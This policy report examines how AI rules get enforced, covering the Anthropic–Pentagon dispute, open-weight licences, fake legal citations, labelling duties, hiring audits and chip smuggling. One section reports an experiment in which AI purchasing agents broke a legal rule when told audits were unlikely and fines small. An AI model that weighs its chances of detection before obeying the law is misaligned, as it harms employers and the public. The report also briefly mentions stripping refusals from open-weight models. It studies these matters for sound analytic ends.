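Anthropic refused. The department then labelled it a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and called its designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon may stop buying Claude, but Lin's order forbids it to punish Anthropic by telling contractors to drop unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

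A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for its views on AI regulation.

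On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider its September ruling. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court rehears the case.

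The dispute tested two of the layers of control, the contract and the restrictions built into Claude. The contract depended on the department's goodwill, because Anthropic could not fully monitor what happened on classified systems. A Pentagon worker told Bloomberg that the company "would never be privy to all the details" of how the military deployed its AI. The restrictions did not depend on that goodwill, because the department could not simply ignore them as it could a contract clause. The appeals court noted that they had stopped Claude from carrying out government users' tasks more than once.

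But a powerful customer can also punish the developer. In the deterrence formula, the sanction *s* normally falls on the person who breaks the rule, whereas here it fell on the company that tried to uphold one. Anthropic kept its terms, but they covered only Claude, and the department is free to choose a supplier with looser ones. Other developers now know that they may be punished if they refuse. Anthropic made this argument in its request to the court, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

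The majority answered that the president and the defense secretary must weigh the risks. Many people would agree that elected leaders and their appointees should decide military policy, rather than a software supplier. If so, limits on military AI need to come from Congress, because a developer's usage policy can restrain a government only while the government accepts it.

### When anyone can download the weights

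A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it. WIRED reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and cut off access worldwide within days, in response to new US export controls. The developer of an open-weight model cannot close users' accounts, read usage logs or recall copies.

Only the licence remains, and it often places few limits on use. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% had a permissive licence, which lets people use a model for almost any purpose.

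Chae and colleagues explain that even the policies that exist may not bind anyone. American courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, because a computer produces them. Some developers' licences also contradict their usage policies. Alibaba, for example, has published a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under a permissive licence that does not allow such restrictions.

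### Whether licence terms survive reuse

People constantly adapt open-weight models and share the results, and a restriction dropped from an adapted model's licence is unlikely to reach the next user. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 models on Hugging Face with the models they were made from. The licence had changed in 15% of cases, usually to a looser one. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the original agreement. When people replaced that licence, they most often used one of two permissive licences with no such requirement.

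The other 85% kept the same licence, but this is little evidence that restrictions get passed on, because many of the original models had none. Someone can also copy Google's terms exactly and then use the model for something those terms forbid.

Programmers are much less likely to keep a model's restrictions when they build it into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced popular models into software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub (*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, 2025). In 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's. Most of the conflicts involved licences written specially for AI, which often limit what people may do with a model. Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with such a licence kept a licence of that kind.

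These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. Under two older sets of compatibility rules, which do not cover AI licences, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the links were in conflict. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably reply that a test for AI licences has to include those licences' terms. But they found the projects by searching code for the names of models, so many of the projects may not contain a copy of the model. They may instead fetch it from Hugging Face, where the original licence still applies. The programmer of such a project may not have breached the licence, although the project's users could easily be unaware of the restrictions.

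These conflicts seem to come from carelessness more than defiance. In 86.4% of them, the programmer could have fixed the problem by choosing a different licence, usually at no cost. The 2025 study of Hugging Face models suggests that pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal action.

### The House warning about Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models. Their report, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compares the trend with the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. Models are harder to trace than installed network equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose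 its origin.

The committees examined three companies. Airbnb, for example, runs adapted Qwen models on computers in the United States, where an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report says that neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Outsiders therefore could not have learned of the use from an invoice or contract. The three companies, which the committees call "illustrative, not exhaustive", cannot show how widespread such use is.

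The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and to introduce an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Barring contractors from using these models has a reasonable chance of working because there are far fewer contractors than businesses that use AI, they could lose valuable contracts, and many engineers in a large firm would know if the list was false. A small supplier that used a renamed model would be much harder to catch.

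Firms would still have a financial reason to break the ban. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. The chairmen also recommend building up American open-weight models, which would give those firms a legal substitute.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker in one respect, because a Chinese developer cannot switch off the copy that Airbnb already runs. The developer could still stop publishing new versions or charge for them, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Companies that relied on regular improvements would then have to pay or switch models, and the committee says switching can take months of work.

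### The case for imperfect access rules

Defenders of access rules can accept all of this and reply that a rule some people evade still stops casual misuse and leaves evidence for later action. British site-blocking supports the first claim, since some people gave up piracy once it became inconvenient. An account check or a refusal probably discourages many people who would misuse a model on impulse, and a user in China who finds Claude too much trouble can use a decent domestic model instead. But nobody has published a count of people who gave up, so the size of this effect is unknown.

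Casual users also don't have to defeat a rule themselves if someone else will do it for them. A reseller can get past the checks and sell access to people who could not have managed it alone. Someone can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model on other users' behalf. The House Homeland Security Committee says this takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That would put off most individuals, but one person can pay it and post the altered model for everyone else.

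The claim about evidence is partly right. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and that it shares technical signs of such campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. But the evidence has so far had little visible effect on the companies Anthropic named, which American courts cannot easily reach. Nine months later, the House committees were still recommending that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction". Evidence should be more useful against a fraudster or a company within reach of the police, but only if someone checks the logs.

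Access rules can also give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. Software companies and banks therefore had five months to find and fix their weaknesses before anyone could download a model of that kind.

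## Duties to label, report and check AI output

A developer can enforce access rules on its own servers, but many other AI rules depend on acts that few people see, such as reading a document before signing it. Court filings are unusual because the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, yet people keep submitting precedents that a chatbot invented.

### False citations in court

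Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules, lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they file an argument. The other side can look up each case cited, and a fake one discredits the person who cited it. Judges also publish their sanctions, so other lawyers can read about them. Journals' disclosure rules have no opposing party to check compliance.

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The list leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

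Penalties vary widely. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October, of which 158 (27%) recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Another case, in 2026, ended in a six-month suspension from practice before a federal appeals court.

The largest sums usually include the opponent's legal fees, so they effectively pay opponents for checking the filings. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, found that federal judges had fined individual lawyers between $250 and $7,500, but one lawyer who misused AI in four linked cases owed $85,568 in fees and costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

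The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The actual fall may be smaller, because Charlotin adds some decisions late. Earlier in the year he described a plateau of 350 to 400 cases a quarter in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, and the totals for the first two quarters are now higher than that.

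Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, not to punishment. The evidence on models is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of false citations fell from about 25% in early models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Models released since may do better.

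Courts have not clearly become harsher either. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) describes a crackdown, but the share of American cases with monetary sanctions fell from 19% (97 of 524) in 2025 to 9% (58 of 668) in 2026 up to late July. Some of the later cases, however, may still have been awaiting a penalty.

### Why public sanctions have not ended it

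Most of the people who file false citations are not lawyers. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted and 64% of the British entries in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes suspected cases. They have no law licence to lose, and Liu and colleagues note that many don't know AI can invent a case and cannot use the commercial databases that would show the case doesn't exist.

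Lawyers should know to check AI citations, but the average financial risk of not checking is small. Suppose a lawyer files ten citations from a model that gets 1.2% of them wrong. The chance of at least one false citation is about 11%. Even if the court always noticed, a 27% chance of then having to pay $3,000 would make the expected cost about $90 per filing. Spending two hours checking the ten cases, at $300 an hour, would cost $600. But occasional very large awards raise the average penalty, and suspension or a ruined reputation can cost far more than a fine. A lawyer who bills by the hour may also get paid for checking.

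That calculation assumes the lawyer has weighed the risk, but many seem simply to trust the AI. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat a false citation, then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When told that quotations in his brief did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 but did not sanction the firm, which already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff.

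Experiments also suggest that warnings and incentives have limits. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT gave inaccurate summaries of academic sources and struggled with complex maths. According to Scientific American, the students checked the summaries more often but not the maths, and some blamed the time limit. In a Wharton School experiment, feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones made people less likely to accept faulty AI advice, but some still did.

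AI use among lawyers is also growing, so the number of cases can rise even if each lawyer becomes more careful. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody counts the filings that contain AI-assisted research, so the rate of false citations is unknown. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that courts should report their sanctions centrally so that researchers could test whether larger sanctions are a deterrent.

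The mistakes are becoming harder to spot. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Anyone can quickly look up whether a case exists, but they have to read it to know whether it supports an argument. Automated checkers can help. The best one Liu and colleagues tested caught 84% of false citations, but its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

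Some authorities want lawyers to vouch explicitly for their citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a Texas proposal under which anyone signing a filing would represent that its citations and quotations are not fabricated. This might remind a careless lawyer to check, but it adds little to lawyers' existing duty. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it.

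### Labels on AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the Act's labelling duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. A separate law postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the labelling duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). As FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Providers of generative AI must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video it produces.

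Organisations that use these systems must also disclose deepfakes and label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to label the text if a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Generators on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, ComplianceHub reports. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL.

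China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and place more of the duty on platforms. AI services must add labels that people can see or hear to content that could mislead the public, and put hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it. If the hidden label is missing but the uploader declares AI use or the platform detects signs of it, the platform must mark the content as possible or suspected AI output. The measures also forbid people to remove labels maliciously.

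Many companies did little labelling before Europe's duties applied. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking. For *Tech platforms promised to label AI content*, the news site Indicator (2025) published 516 AI-generated posts on major social platforms, and only about 30% were correctly labelled. These results reflect voluntary labelling, so they may understate compliance now that fines are possible.

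A regulator can easily check whether providers comply with their duty by generating an image and inspecting the file, and there are far fewer providers than users to check. But a mark can disappear when someone takes a screenshot, and a person running an open-weight model can often switch the marking off. The duty to label text is much harder to enforce, because a publisher can claim that an editor reviewed an article and a regulator can't tell from the article whether anyone did.

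### Audits that employers arrange for themselves

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and substantially influences hiring decisions. An employer that uses such software must get an independent audit every year comparing the software's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants, but the law doesn't require any particular audit result.

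*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law by failing to post an audit, because some may not use such software or may use it only as a minor aid. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

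Publishing an audit can also be riskier for an employer than not publishing one. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, although fines can accumulate daily. An audit showing that software favours men could help a rejected woman sue for discrimination, which could cost the employer far more.

The city did little to change this calculation. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department relied on complaints and received only two in two years. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know is being used, and employers fail to post the notice that would tell them. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

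The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Better inspection would therefore help, and so would a simpler rule requiring every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it used no such software. Anyone could then identify the employers that had posted neither.

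### Human approval of AI decisions

Organisations often promise that a person will approve whatever an AI system recommends. The EU's postponed high-risk rules will require systems to allow effective human oversight. But an approval does not prove that the person checked the recommendation. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% of workers who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

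Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that a computer system flagged claims for the American health insurer Cigna and doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account.

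Programmers also approve most of what AI agents ask to do. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had apparently stopped approving every step and started watching for problems instead, which may be a better use of their attention.

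The volume of requests makes careful approval difficult. Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 400 requests a day, one of which is dangerous. Spending two minutes on each would take more than 13 hours. A reviewer who approves all of them will be right 99.75% of the time, and each harmless request makes the next approval feel safer. If the dangerous request causes damage months later, people may not connect the damage with the approval.

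People skip checks partly because nobody notices the mistakes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study in which this was the main reason service workers did not check AI-generated content. An employer can test whether reviewers are checking by planting known errors in the material they review, much as airport security adds images of weapons to X-ray screens. The employer then has a record of what each reviewer missed. Heavy workloads would still limit how many errors reviewers could catch.

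The duties in this table differ in how much of the required conduct an outsider can verify.

| Duty | Evidence an outsider can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cite real legal cases | The filing and the published cases | Whether the lawyer checked before filing |
| Mark AI-generated images | Files that the generator produces | Who removed a mark later |
| Publish a hiring audit | The employer's website | Whether the employer uses such software |
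| Label AI-written text | Usually none | Who wrote the text and whether anyone reviewed it |
| Review AI output before approving it | Usually none, unless the organisation shares its logs | Whether the reviewer read or understood the output |

### When AI agents have to follow the rule

Companies also give legal duties to AI agents. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants told to keep costs down. A state environmental rule required them to use certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for printer toner and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so obeying the rule cost the company at least $2,400 more. Each model did each version of the task 25 times.

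When the rule was a direct command and the prompt mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the researchers told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for its Gemma 4. Gemini returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Okamoto and colleagues describe this as a cost-benefit approach to the law. They compare it to the behaviour of parents in a study of day-care centres, who collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

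The effect was less general than the paper's introduction suggests. Five of the twelve models still complied with the direct command every time, and for some others compliance fell by only a few runs. More models changed their behaviour when the prompt only mentioned a regulation "covering" such purchases. With that wording, the small fine cut compliance from 60% to 8% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

Mentioning a fine may have weakened something like *m*, the part of compliance in the deterrence formula that doesn't depend on punishment. But the prompt also described detection as unlikely. That could change the choice of a model that otherwise responds as if enforcement were strict, even if moral duty never influenced its choice. The experiment raised the fine and the likelihood of an audit together, so its results can't separate these explanations.

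Under the weaker wording and the small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt included news that another company had been fined. Deadline pressure lowered every model's compliance to 9% or below. Under that pressure, telling the models to obey all laws whatever the user asked restored full compliance only in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

The test involved one simulated purchase and used models that have since been surpassed, so the percentages may not apply to agents now in use. The agents mentioned breaking the rule in 94.5% of their violations. A human reviewer could catch many of these but, like any other reviewer, would face an overwhelming number of requests. For a rule this simple, a company could program its payment system to reject uncertified suppliers instead of relying on the agent or the reviewer.

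## Controls on AI chips and computing power

Governments hope to block forbidden AI development by controlling chips, since nobody can train a leading model without thousands of them. US export controls have made the best chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but many restricted chips have still reached the country. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent chips abroad that they were forbidden to buy.

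### Where a seller can refuse

AI chips are much harder to copy than a model's weights. A server with eight of the best chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, and very few firms can do the hardest steps in making them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips.

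| Stage | Who can refuse | What a buyer can conceal | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML and a few other firms | Which chips the factory will make | Engineers who service the machines |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, Samsung | That the designer is a front for another company | The factory, which has the design |
| Chip sales | Nvidia and a few rivals | The final customer | The seller's compliance staff |
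| Server assembly and resale | Many assemblers and dealers | The final destination | Assemblers, shippers and customs offices |
| Data centres | The owner of the chips | Who rents them and for what | The operator, its landlord and its lenders |

The first three stages are possible control points. The number of firms grows further down the chain, and each resale puts another company between Nvidia and the chip's final user. Most of the known smuggling has taken place at these later stages.

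### US export rules in December 2026

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia may not sell its Blackwell chips to China, but since December 2025 it has been able to sell the H200, which is one generation older, with case-by-case approval from the US government. Few have arrived. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026.

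The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that a licence is also required to sell to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been buying Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without licences, although Trump administration officials disputed that the rules had ever had a gap.

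*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Its rule restricts renting chips to Chinese companies and requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion high. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to accept orders from designers in restricted countries and formally scraps the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced.

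Congress may go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Another, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from selling China an older but still important type of lithography machine.

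A statute would matter because officials can relax their own rules. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Even if exporters must obey a licensing rule, its effect depends on how many licences the government wants to grant.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

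The most thorough independent estimate of chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved in chips with the same total speed as about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of all China's AI compute.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated this figure in two ways. The first method added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because studies of tax evasion suggest a similar rate. This gave a central estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of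 Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000.

The two results are close, but they are based partly on the same cases and news stories. Two alleged schemes, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also make up almost nine-tenths of the first list. In late 2025 Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. If that is right, the first list shrinks by about 40%.

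Most other estimates are compatible with Epoch AI's range. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, uses customs records instead. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap of roughly $3 billion for this one country would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

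*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is very roughly one to two million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chip models, though it includes most of 2026. The paper also notes that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, as the paper partly acknowledges. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so an ordinary server made in Taiwan and shipped legally to China through Malaysia would also widen the gap.

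### Prosecutions and Nvidia's change of position

In the largest case, which became public in March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and others with sending servers to China through a front company. They allege that the company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. The front company was reportedly a Bangkok firm, and Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand has a few hundred. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

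Smuggling is profitable because chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A broker who buys $100 million worth of servers and resells them for $150 million gains $50 million. If the authorities detect one scheme in four, the expected penalty exceeds that gain only when the punishment is worse for the broker than losing $200 million. Prison might well be that bad for an American executive, but a dealer in China, where selling these chips is legal, has little to fear from an American court.

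Nvidia long played down chip smuggling, calling it "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them.

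The Megaspeed case illustrates how much a chip seller can miss or choose to ignore. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia learned at some point that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

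McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes earlier warning signs. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, when Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. After Nvidia cut it off, it reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire concludes from this that leaving enforcement to private companies is dangerous, and complains that Huang would not say how many chips Megaspeed had received.

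A chip seller that reports a suspicious customer may lose an order worth billions, unlike an employer that reports wages. The seller will probably check its customers more closely only if it expects to lose more by staying ignorant. Nvidia may now be in that position.

### What the smuggled chips could train

Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents. It also puts the 660,000 smuggled by the end of that year at roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million. The computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to separate data from Epoch AI (2026). If the stock grew at the same rate, 60% of it, or about 13 million, was new in 2025. Smugglers therefore took

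480,000 ÷ 13,000,000 ≈ 3.7%

of the year's supply. The 90% range for smuggling, 189,000 to 1.29 million, gives a share of between about 1.5% and 10%.

A small share of world supply can still train a very large model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip would perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations, and 480,000 of them would perform

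480,000 × (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷

operations. That is fifteen times the level at which California's law on frontier models begins to apply.

No Chinese developer could have done this, because the chips arrived throughout the year and went to many buyers. One dealer told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. In 90 days, 2,000 H100s would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, 250 times fewer. The danger from smuggling therefore depends heavily on whether a few buyers can gather the chips in one place. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases are worrying, although there are only two of them, because each involved tens of thousands of chips.

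### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them. Until November 2026, they could generally rent chips in another country, as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others on this basis. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the AI compute available to Chinese companies.

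The November rule requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That many H100s running for a year at 40% of their top speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations.

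Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work across its own sites. But a customer might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, none of which would know about the others. Those chips would work well enough for answering users' questions but poorly for training one large model, because training would require them to exchange data constantly over long distances.

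The rule relies on data centres, chip factories and exporters, which must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so an operator cannot avoid liability by refusing to ask. Operators that were already renting out large amounts of computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop.

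ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a broader "know your customer" scheme, similar to banks' identity checks, because the government cannot otherwise tell how people are getting round its rules. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips each customer uses. The companies know less about who controls a shell company, and even less about what a customer is computing. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for users. The same chips can train a language model, so unless the operator monitors the work, it will have only the customer's word that the exemption applies.

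The rule has had a large immediate effect. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues report that banks have paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Banks are useful enforcers because a lender loses money if the borrower's main tenant becomes illegal. But the rule is only weeks old, and its effect could fade without enforcement, as the effect of Sweden's 2009 copyright law did.

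Nanos and colleagues point out that export controls do not forbid Chinese companies to build data centres in the United States and use the chips remotely from abroad. According to McGuire, suppliers can also sell AI chips without a licence to Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, because the sale takes place in the United States.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to tell whether an exported chip has gone somewhere forbidden. A company could inspect the site, vouch for the chip's location or have the chip report it.

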